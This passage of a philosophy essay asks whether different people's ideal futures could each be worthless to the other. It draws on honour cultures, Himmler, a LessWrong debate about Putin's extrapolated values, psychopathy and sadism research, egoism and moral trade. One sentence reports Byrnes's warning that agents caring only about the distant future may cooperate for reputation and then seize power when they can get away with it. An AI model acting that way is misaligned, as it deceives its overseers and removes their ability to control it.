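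Anyone who expects death in battle to take them to Valhalla has a factual reason to prefer it to death in bed. The fighting in Valhalla also has a purpose, because the god Odin is gathering an army for the battle at the end of the world. But *Hávamál*, a collection of Norse verse, also praises honour without appealing to Valhalla, saying that cattle and kinsmen die but a good name does not. A warrior who stopped believing the myths but would still rather die than be dishonoured probably values honour for its own sake.

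Circumstances may explain how people come to hold such values. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) argue that cultures of honour tend to develop among herders, whose animals are easy to steal and who often can't rely on a state to punish thieves. A man in that position is safer if everyone knows he answers insults with violence. They found signs that these attitudes had survived among white people in the American South, where herding has almost disappeared and people can call the police.

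In one experiment, researchers wrote to employers across the United States, posing as a job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In others, he had stolen a car because his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. In another experiment, an actor bumped into white male students and insulted them. Southerners' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when nobody insulted them. The insult made little difference to the northerners.

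Doris and Plakias think this disagreement might well survive under ideal conditions. Southerners seem willing to excuse other men's violence as well as their own, both sides agree about what happened in the fight, and nobody has independent evidence that southerners are impaired. Critics reply that the evidence doesn't show what either group would think after systematic reflection. Fraser and Hauser (2010) add that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence. If so, they share the value, and a difference in its strength usually affects people's ideals much less than lacking the value would.

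Vivid experience can change such values. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. Owen wrote a poem about watching a man choke in a gas attack, and ended it by calling Horace's line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country an "old Lie". But Ernst Jünger, a German officer in the same war, saw similar horrors, was wounded repeatedly and went on to celebrate combat in his books. It is hard to say which of them saw clearly, because philosophers disagree about whether strong emotion distorts or improves moral judgement.

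Daniel would find much to like in Valhalla, including friendship, courage and skill, but would count the daily wounds as a serious flaw. He would like it much less if the warrior insisted that people should die permanently, on the grounds that courage means little when everyone recovers by evening. Ruth would see a few happy evenings that took enormous resources to produce, so Valhalla would be close to worthless to her, or bad if the wounds hurt enough. A warrior who saw no point in pleasure without courage would find her ideal future close to worthless too. Of the real cases here, Ruth and the warrior come closest to mutual worthlessness, provided he applies his values as strictly as she applies hers.

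### Sympathy overruled on principle

Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps. He argues that Himmler had ordinary sympathy but overrode it because he thought he should. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He told his physician, Felix Kersten, that the killing would be a great burden for him, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a divided mind. In a small way, a mother who hands her terrified child to a doctor also acts against her sympathy because of what she believes is right.

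Bennett contrasts Himmler with Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, sets out to turn him in, and finds that he can't. He concludes that he is weak and wicked, and never considers that his principles might be wrong. Bennett thinks people should let their sympathies influence their principles, as Owen did, but people who feel sympathy may not do this. So even if every normal brain has a drive for compassion, people can end up with values that give it almost no weight.

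The evidence about Himmler is weaker than Bennett suggests. Himmler had an obvious motive to make his generals feel noble, and historians have found Kersten's memoirs unreliable in places. Himmler's values are also a poor example of fundamental disagreement, because his stated reason for the murders depended on false beliefs about race. He said that the Nazis had to "cleanse the soil" before it could bear fruit, which is a false claim about cause and effect. He might also have failed the test of impartiality. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined asking a Nazi what should happen to him if he turned out to be Jewish, and thought that only a rare fanatic would answer that he should die.

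Correcting Himmler's beliefs about race might not have made him care about other nations. He told the generals that he cared whether they prospered or starved only insofar as Germany needed them as slaves. Given the values he held, his ideal future would presumably have been a universe of people he counted as German, served by slaves while the slaves were useful. Nearly everyone else would call that future bad. If machines had replaced the slaves and the remaining people lived well, someone with linear values who counted only total happiness might rate it highly, despite the murders that led to it. Many people would see this as an objection to judging futures by total happiness.

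Bennett considers the morality of Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, even worse than Himmler's. Edwards thought that God was right to torture sinners forever, and that the people in heaven would rejoice at the sight. He reasoned that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. Edwards's perfectly just universe would therefore contain both endless bliss and endless agony, and most people would think such a universe worse than extinction.

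Much of this depends on Edwards's belief that God exists. He held that moral standards are independent of God, so he could have lost his faith and still believed that the punishment should fit the crime. But without an infinitely excellent being to offend, no crime would have deserved eternal torture. Without that torture, his idea of heaven might have suited Daniel quite well.

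## Dictators, sadists and people without empathy

If Bennett is right, Himmler overrode his sympathy on principle. Other people seem to have little sympathy to override, and some enjoy hurting others. In April 2026, Habryka started an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether such a person's ideal future would be terrible, empty or surprisingly good. Habryka's post was about Vladimir Putin, and a reply in May took a darker view.

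### Why a dictator's ideal might be good

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka asks what Putin would do with the universe if he no longer had to fight for power and acted on his reflective values. Habryka claims only that being a dictator is weak evidence that someone's reflective values are terrible. Habryka doesn't assume moral realism and accepts that people's values might diverge radically as they reflect.

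Reaching the top of an autocracy takes extraordinary skill, so Habryka thinks the process must select mostly for competence, not cruelty. Circumstances also explain much of what dictators do, because a ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy their loyalty and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections for its own sake, and guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

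Even if selection favours competence far more than ruthlessness, extreme ruthlessness could be much more common among rulers than among people in general. Suppose the two traits are independent, both follow bell curves, and the person who rises to the top of a million has the highest total score, with ruthlessness counting 0.3 times as much as competence. On average, the winner will be about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean for competence and only 1.4 for ruthlessness, which is about the 92nd percentile and close to Habryka's guess. But about 18 per cent of such winners would be among the most ruthless 1.2 per cent of the population, making extreme ruthlessness 15 times as common among them as among people in general. One commenter also doubts that the two traits are separate, because the skill that keeps a dictator in power is stopping rivals from combining, and Stalin's paranoia helped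 him do that.

Habryka then argues that even ruthless rulers have ordinary attachments. Putin has friends, and he probably has people he loves, a sense of beauty and a wish to see his country prosper. With nothing left to fear, he might fill the universe with happy people, perhaps his descendants or copies of himself, who tell the kinds of stories humans tell.

### What indifference would produce

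Putin might still not care about most other people. Habryka thinks that a ruler who was completely indifferent to some kind of person would not create any, since nobody makes vast numbers of things they don't care about. The ruler might create beings for a purpose, as farmers breed cows for meat. But the most efficient source of meat is muscle that grows on its own, or a factory, and neither would suffer. If some efficient process did involve suffering, a ruler with a whole universe of resources would need only a tiny amount of concern to choose another.

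How much a ruler must care about suffering to prevent it depends on how many resources that would take. A ruler willing to give up at most a millionth of his resources would prevent suffering only if painless methods required less than that. Nobody knows how much they would require. Some aims also inherently involve suffering. One commenter imagines a ruler who loves authentic wilderness, creates immense amounts of it, and doesn't mind that wild animals suffer.

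Another commenter asks why Habryka applies this reasoning to suffering and not to happiness. If a ruler wants admirers, and the most efficient admirer can't suffer, it may not be capable of joy or love either. The future would then be empty, which is better than terrible but still not good.

Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who would prefer extinction to Putin controlling advanced AI, describes another way the future could be nearly empty. A selfish ruler might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court around him. Habryka replies that most people want children and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the galaxies.

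A future containing only the court would be so small that Ruth's linear values would score it at about 0, whether the court's members were happy or terrified. Daniel would give the terrified court a far worse score if his values had a low ceiling and he totalled good and bad things separately.

### Whether a ruler would change

Several commenters doubt that a ruler would stop being ruthless once he no longer needed to be. People can start doing something as a means to an end and come to value it for its own sake. A ruler who has humiliated rivals for thirty years to stay safe may come to enjoy humiliating people. Byrnes's account of the brain predicts this, because a thought that keeps leading to success becomes appealing in itself.

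Kaj Sotala points out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check their power. This is some evidence against Habryka's view, but none of them was as secure as someone who controlled every reachable galaxy, so fear may still have driven them. Hereditary kings might be a better test, since many never had to fight for the throne. One participant in the debate looked at some who had lived under little pressure and judged that about half were good rulers, while the rest favoured the nobles around them and ignored everyone else. If this informal impression is right, the bad kings' main fault was neglect, which doesn't require cruelty or an unusual brain.

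Some pessimists worry more about neglect of outsiders than about sadism. Most people care a great deal about a few others and very little about outsiders, and a ruler could keep that attitude while becoming far more intelligent. Habryka accepts that many people care nothing for some others, but doubts that anyone cares about no one at all. But caring about one's own family or nation doesn't protect the people outside it.

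A ruler might also refuse to reflect on his values. Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that Putin wouldn't listen to AI advisers who contradicted his convictions or implied that he was a bad person. Habryka answers that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to acquire more of it. But someone can become more intelligent without questioning their values. Putin might even make his values permanent, since any change in them would be a loss by his present standards. Habryka's claim is about reflective values, so it could still be true, but the future Putin actually chose might depend on his present ones.

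The reply posted in May uses Hitler to illustrate how the result of reflection could depend on the order of its steps. If he first gained perfect knowledge of economics and psychology, he might realise that the Jews hadn't caused the problems he blamed on them, and give up his antisemitism. If he first gained the power to edit his own mind, he might make his hatred immune to anything he learned later.

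Readers of the reply objected that a hatred based on a false belief is a means to other ends, so Hitler would gain nothing by making it permanent. This objection works only if his hatred was a means. Readers also pointed out that Yudkowsky intended CEV to take account of every way a person's reflection might go. That makes the result less arbitrary, but it leaves us with a range of answers to consider about what Hitler would want.

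One of Habryka's critics argues that nobody has defined extrapolation precisely enough to support any prediction about Putin. Some versions might drive a person mad, and the outcome would then depend more on the process than on the person. This objection seems right about exact predictions but weaker against comparisons between people, because a process equally likely to ruin anyone's values gives us no special reason to fear Putin's.

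### How many people are psychopaths

The debate relies heavily on guesses about how many people don't care about others. Psychologists study this mostly as psychopathy, a combination of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults, none recruited from prisons or clinics. The studies' estimates ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, and the combined figure was 4.5 per cent.

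Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the measure. Studies that used versions of the Psychopathy Checklist gave a combined estimate of 1.2 per cent, while those that used other measures, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4 per cent. In the full Checklist, an assessor uses an interview and case files to score 20 items from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Researchers developed it in prisons, and some items concern juvenile delinquency and breaking parole. A callous accountant who had never broken the law would get no points for these items, although the accountant's ideal future might show as little concern for other people as a burglar's.

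Sanz-García and colleagues also found a rate of 12.9 per cent in samples from organisations, compared with 1.9 per cent in the wider community. This fits the suspicion that callous people seek power or are good at getting it. But the higher figure comes from only three studies of 668 people in total, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 25 per cent. The participants included purchasing staff and junior employees of an advertising agency, so the result is weak evidence about heads of state.

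*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the personality scores of 682 people. It estimated the rate at around 0.55 per cent, or about four people in the sample, and at around 1.65 per cent for a milder form. Psychology students recruited the participants from among their friends and relatives, so the sample may have left out people whom nobody wanted to invite. Even so, the guess in the LessWrong debate that about 10 per cent of people are psychopaths looks too high.

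Small numbers of people can still do a lot of harm. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) cites a finding that 0.7 per cent of the British population accounted for 17.5 per cent of violent incidents over five years, about 30 times the rate of everyone else. But we can't infer a person's ideal future from his criminal record. A man who starts fights when he is drunk or wants money may not want anyone to suffer in a universe where he already has everything.

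### A separate kind of person or one end of a range

If psychopaths were a distinct kind of person, we could exclude them from the question and consider everyone else. Researchers test for distinct kinds by measuring how strongly the signs of a condition correlate. If a population contains two separate groups, one callous and one not, remorselessness and shallow emotion might be nearly unrelated within each group, but they would be strongly correlated among people with middling scores, where the two groups mix. If callousness varies smoothly across the population, the correlation should not peak in the middle.

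A 2010 review, *The 'antisocial' person*, describes early Canadian research on mentally disordered offenders that found evidence of a distinct group. However, the evidence was for antisocial behaviour, not the emotional traits, and other researchers questioned the method. More recently, the study *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* found that callousness and lack of emotion vary along a continuum. The 2026 review *Categories or dimensions?* reports that tests for distinct groups have generally found a continuum in most adult psychiatric conditions too. A continuum is the better-supported view, but according to the review, the tests can mislead when a condition is rare, so they might miss a distinct group that made up only 1 per cent of a sample.

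A recent experiment measured something closer to what people want for others. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) compared 288 people who scored above about the 95th percentile on a psychopathy questionnaire with 427 others. Most of the first group came through a website for people affected by psychopathy. Each participant imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at 1 to a stranger at 100. They then chose between keeping an amount from 75 to 155 dollars for themselves and splitting 150 dollars equally with someone on the list.

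The researchers modelled the amount v that a participant would give up for the person at position N as

v = V₀ / (1 + kN),

where V₀ is the value of the reward and k measures how fast concern declines with distance. The decline was steeper in people with higher psychopathy scores. To see what k means, take someone whose k is 0.05. They value a stranger's gain at about a sixth of V₀. If k were 0.5, the figure would be about 2 per cent.

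Two per cent might be enough for Habryka's argument, since a ruler with vast resources needs only a little concern for others. But the formula never reaches 0, however large k is, so it can't show that everyone cares at least slightly about strangers. The last choice in each set is more informative, because participants got 75 dollars whether or not they shared. Anyone who still refused to share denied someone money for no gain. Nero and colleagues score this refusal as 0, the same as indifference, so their measure doesn't distinguish not caring about a stranger from wanting the stranger to lose out.

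People who donate a kidney to a stranger may be at the opposite end of the range from psychopaths. A 2014 study led by Abigail Marsh, who also worked on the discounting experiment, compared brain scans of 19 such donors and 20 other people. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in fear, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier research had found the reverse in psychopaths. The sample was small, and results from one brain region can't show that psychopaths and donors differ along a single scale. But Nero and colleagues cite work in which highly altruistic people's concern declined unusually slowly with distance, as we would expect if there were such a scale.

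### When other people's pain is the aim

Habryka has argued that because psychopathy lies on a spectrum, it is unlikely that anyone completely lacks concern for others. Byrnes replies that the spectrum extends past indifference, from compassion through callousness to pleasure in another person's pain, so its smoothness is no reason for optimism.

Some ordinary people enjoy cruelty too. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose among unpleasant tasks that included cleaning toilets, holding a hand in ice water and killing live bugs in a grinder. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs themselves, and people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to do so. In a second experiment, sadistic people were willing to do tedious work for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Sotala mentions people who post flashing images on forums for epileptics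 because they find triggering seizures funny.

A hidden barrier in the grinder kept the bugs safe, so anyone who enjoyed killing them was enjoying an illusion. It matters whether sadists would knowingly accept an illusion. One of Habryka's commenters says people would drop some desires, such as the desire to watch films, if fulfilling them stopped feeling good, but would keep others, such as a parent's desire to look after a child. The commenter thinks the desire to dominate others is more like the first kind. If so, a sadist might be content with realistic victims who felt nothing. But some sadists may care about reality as much as Daniel does and want the pain to be real.

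The amount of suffering also depends on whether the desire for it grows with the available resources. Habryka imagines a ruler who hates a man called Bob and tortures him on Earth forever while the other galaxies flourish. This is horrifying, but the ruler has little reason to create a trillion copies of him. Sotala disagrees, because someone with an obsessive hatred might never feel that Bob had suffered enough and might keep making copies of him. Habryka thinks few people would endorse such a compulsion after reflection. Sotala answers that the hater would realize reflection might lead to mercy, and so would reflect in a way that protected the hatred.

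The May reply guesses, without data, that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would still value others' suffering for its own sake after reflection. One reader put the share who would want suffering on a large scale below 5 per cent, arguing that many more people want revenge on particular enemies than want a universe of pain. The experiments with bugs and noise can't settle this, because they show only that some people enjoy small cruelties now.

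People who agree about a ruler's psychology may still disagree about whether to prefer extinction. Habryka puts the chance that Putin has a taste for torture itself at about 3 per cent. Suppose that taste would lead to a universe full of agony, which Daniel considers x times as bad as his own ideal is good. Suppose also that he otherwise values Putin's future at 0.3 times his ideal. Putin's future is then worth 0.97 × 0.3 − 0.03x on average, which is negative if x is more than 9.7. Someone who wanted 12.5 happy people for every tortured one, as some of the Americans in Caviola and colleagues' experiments did, would therefore prefer extinction.

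If x were exactly 9.7, the average would be 0, but this wouldn't make Putin's ideal worthless to Daniel. Daniel would face a large chance of a fairly good future and a small chance of a dreadful one, and he would care very much which he got.

### Where a normal brain ends

The definition of a biologically normal brain excludes some callous people but not all. The main American psychiatric manual treats psychopathy as a form of antisocial personality disorder. Chinchilla and colleagues argue that the two are different, and note that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits don't meet the criteria for the disorder. These people count as normal unless they have another diagnosis.

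We could also exclude them by setting a cut-off for psychopathy, but who was excluded would depend on the measure we used. If callousness followed a bell curve, a cut-off that excluded 1.2 per cent of people would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and one that excluded 5.4 per cent would be about 1.6 above. Someone two standard deviations above the average would count as normal under the first cut-off but disordered under the second. Either cut-off would remove the most extreme cases but leave others that are nearly as difficult.

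We can't draw the line between normal and disordered brains from biology alone either. The brains of people who donate a kidney to a stranger seem, on average, to differ from other people's in the opposite direction from psychopaths' brains, yet nobody calls that generosity a disorder. Doctors and courts have good practical reasons to treat the two groups differently, since psychopaths often harm people and donors help them, but those reasons don't settle whose brain is normal.

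Low empathy, at least in its less extreme forms, therefore falls within the range of normal brains, and mild sadism probably does too. A sadist who wanted real suffering on a vast scale would, like Caligula, create a future that others considered bad rather than worthless, so people who are merely indifferent to others are better candidates for mutually worthless futures. One example would be a callous man who wanted nothing but galaxies full of monuments to himself, much like the man who counts blades of grass. But few people want only monuments, and even a man with no feeling for anyone else usually wants a long and pleasant life for himself.

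## Caring about oneself and caring about what others want

If two people each want a long and pleasant life for themselves, they have the same kind of values but want different people to benefit, so each can still find the other's ideal future worthless.

Suppose that Leo and Clara are egoists, people whose only ultimate aim is their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim that everyone is like this psychological egoism, but we need only two such people here. Leo would use every galaxy to keep himself alive and blissful for as long as possible, and Clara would do the same for herself. Neither would keep the other alive, since that would use energy. To Leo, a universe without him is no better than extinction, so he gives Clara's ideal a 0, and she gives his a 0 for the same reason.

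Reflection might not help them. They could agree about every fact and every theory, including what makes a life go well, and still be in conflict over whose life should go well. Forethought similarly argues that even if two self-interested people had superintelligent advisers who reached the same conclusion about what is good overall, neither person would have to care about that conclusion.

Leo might even admit that Clara's future is as good as his from an impartial point of view. They would then agree about what is good and differ only in what they want. Our question is about what people want, so Leo and Clara are still an example of mutual worthlessness, though a less surprising one than Ruth and Daniel would be.

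An egoist's ideal can also suit someone else very well. If Leo wanted every galaxy filled with blissful copies of himself, Ruth might score his universe close to 1, since she doesn't care whose bliss it is. He would score hers 0 because none of the minds in it would be his.

Few people are pure egoists, and most also care about their family, friends or nation. Two people who cared about separate groups would be in much the same position as Leo and Clara. But such groups can merge. If Leo and Clara each wanted galaxies full of their own descendants, and one of his children married one of hers, Leo and Clara would both value that couple's descendants.

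### Whether selfish wants run out

Selfish people can sometimes be satisfied by the same future. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about people as paperclip maximisers imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and nobody cares whether others starve. Each person is a paperclip maximiser from everyone else's point of view, yet they would all welcome a machine that fed everybody. The commenter concluded that sometimes your values don't have to be in control, as long as they are included.

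This works because a person can eat only so much. Someone in that world is equally satisfied whether they eat alone or everyone eats, so a little goodwill would be enough to make them choose for everyone to eat. Leo's wish for the longest possible life may have no such limit. If 8 billion people shared the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, he would get two and a half. He would score that future close to 1 if one galaxy could give him nearly everything he wanted. If his values were linear, he would score it at one 8-billionth.

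Most people have some wants that can be fully satisfied and at least a little concern for strangers. Forethought considers whether this would make very rich people altruistic. Suppose a woman prefers spending on herself to giving for the first million dollars of her yearly income. If her own wants weaken as she satisfies them and her concern for strangers doesn't, she will give away everything above the million. With 10 million dollars a year she gives 90 per cent, and with a billion she gives 99.9 per cent. If she cared less about strangers, she would start giving at a higher income, but someone who controlled whole galaxies would probably be far above that income.

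Forethought accepts that the wants that diminish most slowly will determine how people use most resources, but doubts that those wants will be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to themselves. Two rivals might each want larger works of art than the other has, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

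Donations by today's billionaires give the argument little support. Forethought estimates their total wealth at about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5 per cent. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought also reports very little correlation between how rich people are and what share they give. We would expect this if concern for strangers levelled off as quickly as selfish wants do. For example, if people's satisfaction from each kind of spending rose with the logarithm of the amount, they would give the same share at every income.

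However, billionaires keep much of the other 94 per cent invested rather than spending it on themselves, perhaps because they want to control their companies or intend to give the money away later. Even the richest also own far less than a galaxy, so the 6 per cent figure is weak evidence about what someone who could have anything would do.

Even if great wealth made everyone altruistic, Ruth and Daniel would still disagree, because neither wants the galaxies for themselves. Wealth might even make such conflicts worse, because once people have satisfied the wants that have a limit, only their linear wants remain, and two people with different linear values can't both have all the galaxies.

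### Wanting other people to get what they want

Altruism would do more to connect people's ideals if it included concern for what others want, not only for their happiness. A father who wants his daughter to be happy may hope she doesn't get the war reporting job she wants. If he also wants her to have what she wants, he has a reason to hope she gets it.

*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes this kind of concern as part of niceness. A nice person gives other people's preferences some weight in their own right, even when those people have very different values. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay thinks this is the main reason for optimism about what people would do with unlimited power. If one of the things A wants is for B to get what B wants, B's ideal future will contain something A values, however far B pursues B's own values.

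To make this precise, suppose that Daniel cares about what Ruth wants, and that his score for any future is

(1 − w) × D + w × R,

where R is Ruth's score for that future, D is what it is worth by the rest of Daniel's values, and w is the weight he gives to her wishes. In Ruth's ideal future, R is 1. If Daniel sees nothing else of value in it, D is 0 and his score is w. With a w of 0.1, he values her universe at 0.1 or slightly more, since we have to rescale the results so that his own ideal scores 1.

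Extremal Goodhart doesn't undermine this result, because Ruth's score is part of Daniel's, not just correlated with it. The result also doesn't require Ruth to care about Daniel's wishes. If her ideal universe is worth 0.1 to him, their ideals aren't mutually worthless, even if his is worth nothing to her.

But w may be tiny. If Daniel divides his 0.1 equally among 8 billion people, his weight on Ruth's wishes is one 80-billionth. This concern then gives her universe noticeable value for him only if many other people also get what they want in it. If all 8 billion scored it at 0.3 on average, their wishes would make it worth 0.03 to him. If nearly all of them thought as little of it as he does, it would be worth almost nothing. This kind of concern can therefore add much more value to a close friend's ideal future than to a stranger's.

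Nobody seems to have measured how much weight people give to strangers' wishes. Some participants in the debate over Carlsmith's earlier essay think most people care about each other's preferences for their own sake, while others think self-interest explains most cooperation. Everyday behaviour can't easily settle this, because a selfish baker who wants customers to come back behaves much like a kind one.

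### Whether the concern would last

Reflection could remove a person's concern for what others want. Ruth may once have wanted her friends to get what they wanted, but as a strict hedonist, she gives no weight to Daniel's wish for understanding unless fulfilling it would make someone happier.

Reflection could also lead someone to care about more people but much less about what any one of them wants, if they acted on its conclusions. Forethought imagines someone who, while choosing a birthday present for their partner, suspects that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special importance. Forethought doubts that most people would act on such a conclusion. Close ties may therefore last longest in people who don't act on the values they would reach through reflection.

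Power could weaken the concern too. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argues that humanity shouldn't hand parts of the universe to AIs with different values until it understands ethics better, because it can always do so later. Carlsmith replies that a few people could use the same argument to keep everything from the rest of humanity. Dai thinks the two cases differ in important ways, one being that small groups shouldn't trust themselves with so much power. Many seemingly idealistic people refused to share power once they had it. Another commenter, Tamsin Leake, wonders how many of them had only been pretending to be idealists. That would be hard to find out, since good pretenders would have made the same promises as sincere idealists.

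Byrnes is more hopeful about reflection, and claims in the same discussion that humans show that a mind can keep caring about norms after examining its own preferences. But Byrnes also warns that agents who care only about the distant future can cooperate while it helps their reputation and seize power when they can get away with it, which gives them an advantage over agents who also care about norms. This is a reason to worry about who will end up in control, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether ordinary people really care about each other.

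### People who don't exist yet

Nearly everyone who would live in Ruth's or Daniel's universe doesn't exist yet. If Daniel cares about what they want, he should find much value in Ruth's universe, because every mind in it wants bliss and gets it. But by the same reasoning, he should value a universe of minds that wanted only paperclips and had plenty of them. Anyone who can design minds can fulfil the wishes of future people by creating people who are easy to satisfy. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which counts only how far people's preferences are satisfied, partly because of the problems that possible people raise.

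C. S. Lewis raised a related worry in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in a later essay. Lewis imagined a generation of "conditioners" with the power to decide what all later generations would value. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith doubts that tolerance towards people with different values is enough to answer this worry.

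Daniel might similarly object that the minds in Ruth's universe get what they want only because she made them want it. But Ruth could say the same about his universe if he created people who loved learning Greek. Daniel and Ruth can both care about future people's wishes and still disagree about which people to create.

### Wishes that seem pointless or cruel

Few people would want every wish fulfilled. Carlsmith thinks we should treat people with different values with respect and help them when this requires little of us, but not adopt their preferences as our own, especially if those preferences are evil rather than merely meaningless. If Daniel gave a weight of 0.1 to another person's wishes, that person's ideal would still be bad by his values whenever D was below about −0.11. Caligula's universe would be far worse than that, and Daniel would probably give no weight to a wish for victims.

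Harmless wishes matter more to our question, since cruel ones mostly lead to bad futures, not worthless ones. Daniel can be glad if the man who wants to count blades of grass gets his lawns. But Daniel would probably be about as glad if the man had one large garden as if he had every galaxy. If Daniel's other values are linear, this gladness is also negligible compared with the value of what Daniel could have done with the galaxies. The man's ideal future may then be worth almost nothing to Daniel, even if Daniel sincerely wishes him well.

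### Leaving other people alone

People can also respect someone's choices without wanting that person to get what they want. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips, which they store in their own backyards and warehouses. Liberals would usually say that this is the group's own business, like a neighbour's stamp collecting or taste for noise music. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs.

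Carlsmith then supposes that the group grows so rich through honest work and trade that it controls most of humanity's future. Its members still respect everyone's rights, and everyone else has far more space than people have today, but nearly all reachable resources become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. He also thinks it differs greatly from a future in which the group kills people and takes their property, and that it wouldn't justify the same violence in response.

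This kind of tolerance limits what people may do to each other, but it doesn't make them value each other's ideals. Daniel could think it wrong to take a single galaxy from Ruth and still give her universe a 0.

Ruth's tolerance would affect Daniel more than his own would. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, kill everyone, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. If Ruth also valued other people's boundaries, her ideal future would leave everyone now alive with a home and room for their own projects. If she left Daniel a single galaxy, he would still score her future at almost 0 if his values were linear, but perhaps close to 1 if he were easygoing.

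It is hard to say where one person's space ends and another's begins. The commenter tailcalled points out that parents decide what their children eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated. To distinguish these things from abuse, we have to ask not only whether someone crossed a boundary but also whether they harmed the child, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Tailcalled also warns that someone could create huge numbers of copies of the simplest being whose boundaries others had to respect. Carlsmith accepts that such questions are difficult, and that preventing torture or genocide can justify crossing a boundary. Nobody owns distant galaxies yet, so Ruth and Daniel could agree to respect each other's homes and still disagree about what to do with almost all of the universe.

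## What people with different ideals could still agree on

Ruth and Daniel might agree on who gets which galaxies while still disagreeing about what to use them for. Whether they would then have a shared idea of a good future depends on what that phrase means. It can mean a common ideal, a single future that everyone likes best. It can also mean an acceptable future, which nobody would have chosen but everyone considers good enough. Or it can mean a fair procedure for dividing resources or making decisions, which people accept before they know the outcome.

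Even if Ruth and Daniel find each other's preferred futures worthless, there may be a future they would both accept, since a universe with some galaxies of bliss and some of striving could be worth a good deal to both. If no future were good enough for both, they could still agree on a procedure for choosing one. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects. They would achieve much more by working together on one project, but each thinks that joining the other's would be slightly worse than working alone. Tossing a coin to choose a joint project can then be better, by both people's values, than working separately.

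MacAskill has expressed a similar hope about society as a whole. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his book, quotes a passage in which people with different visions cooperate and trade until society is "sufficiently good for everyone". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes that people agree only on a good intermediate stage. It borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that there are also primary goods for whole societies, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to trade. Ruth and Daniel could both want all of these, just as they both want better medicine. But this is again an agreement about means, so it would help them only until they had to decide what to use the wealth for.

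### Trading across moral differences

Ord describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would make the change for its own sake, but each thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that people can make only because their moral views differ.

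Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would mostly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Rebecca would count the two original donations as a net $500 for her side, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as at the gun rights charity.

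Such deals require a lot of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have become vegetarian anyway. Receipts and penalties can help with the first problem but not the second. Moral trade may also encourage bad behaviour, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

Many people seem willing to make these trades. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) offered 2,244 Americans an imaginary deal much like Rebecca and Christopher's. 86.2 per cent accepted when the donations were to political parties, and 73 per cent did when they were to campaigns for and against abortion. People with strong views were less keen, giving an average of 6.48 out of 10 when asked whether the deal would make the world better, compared with 7.16 among people with weaker views. Reading about how members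 of Congress trade votes made people less willing, perhaps because it made the deal seem grubby. According to the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, making such trades may itself increase political tolerance.

The participants weren't giving up real money, so the true figures may be lower. The deal was also easy to accept because it included a charity, such as a children's hospital, that both sides supported. People with opposed plans for the galaxies may have no similar option that they both support.

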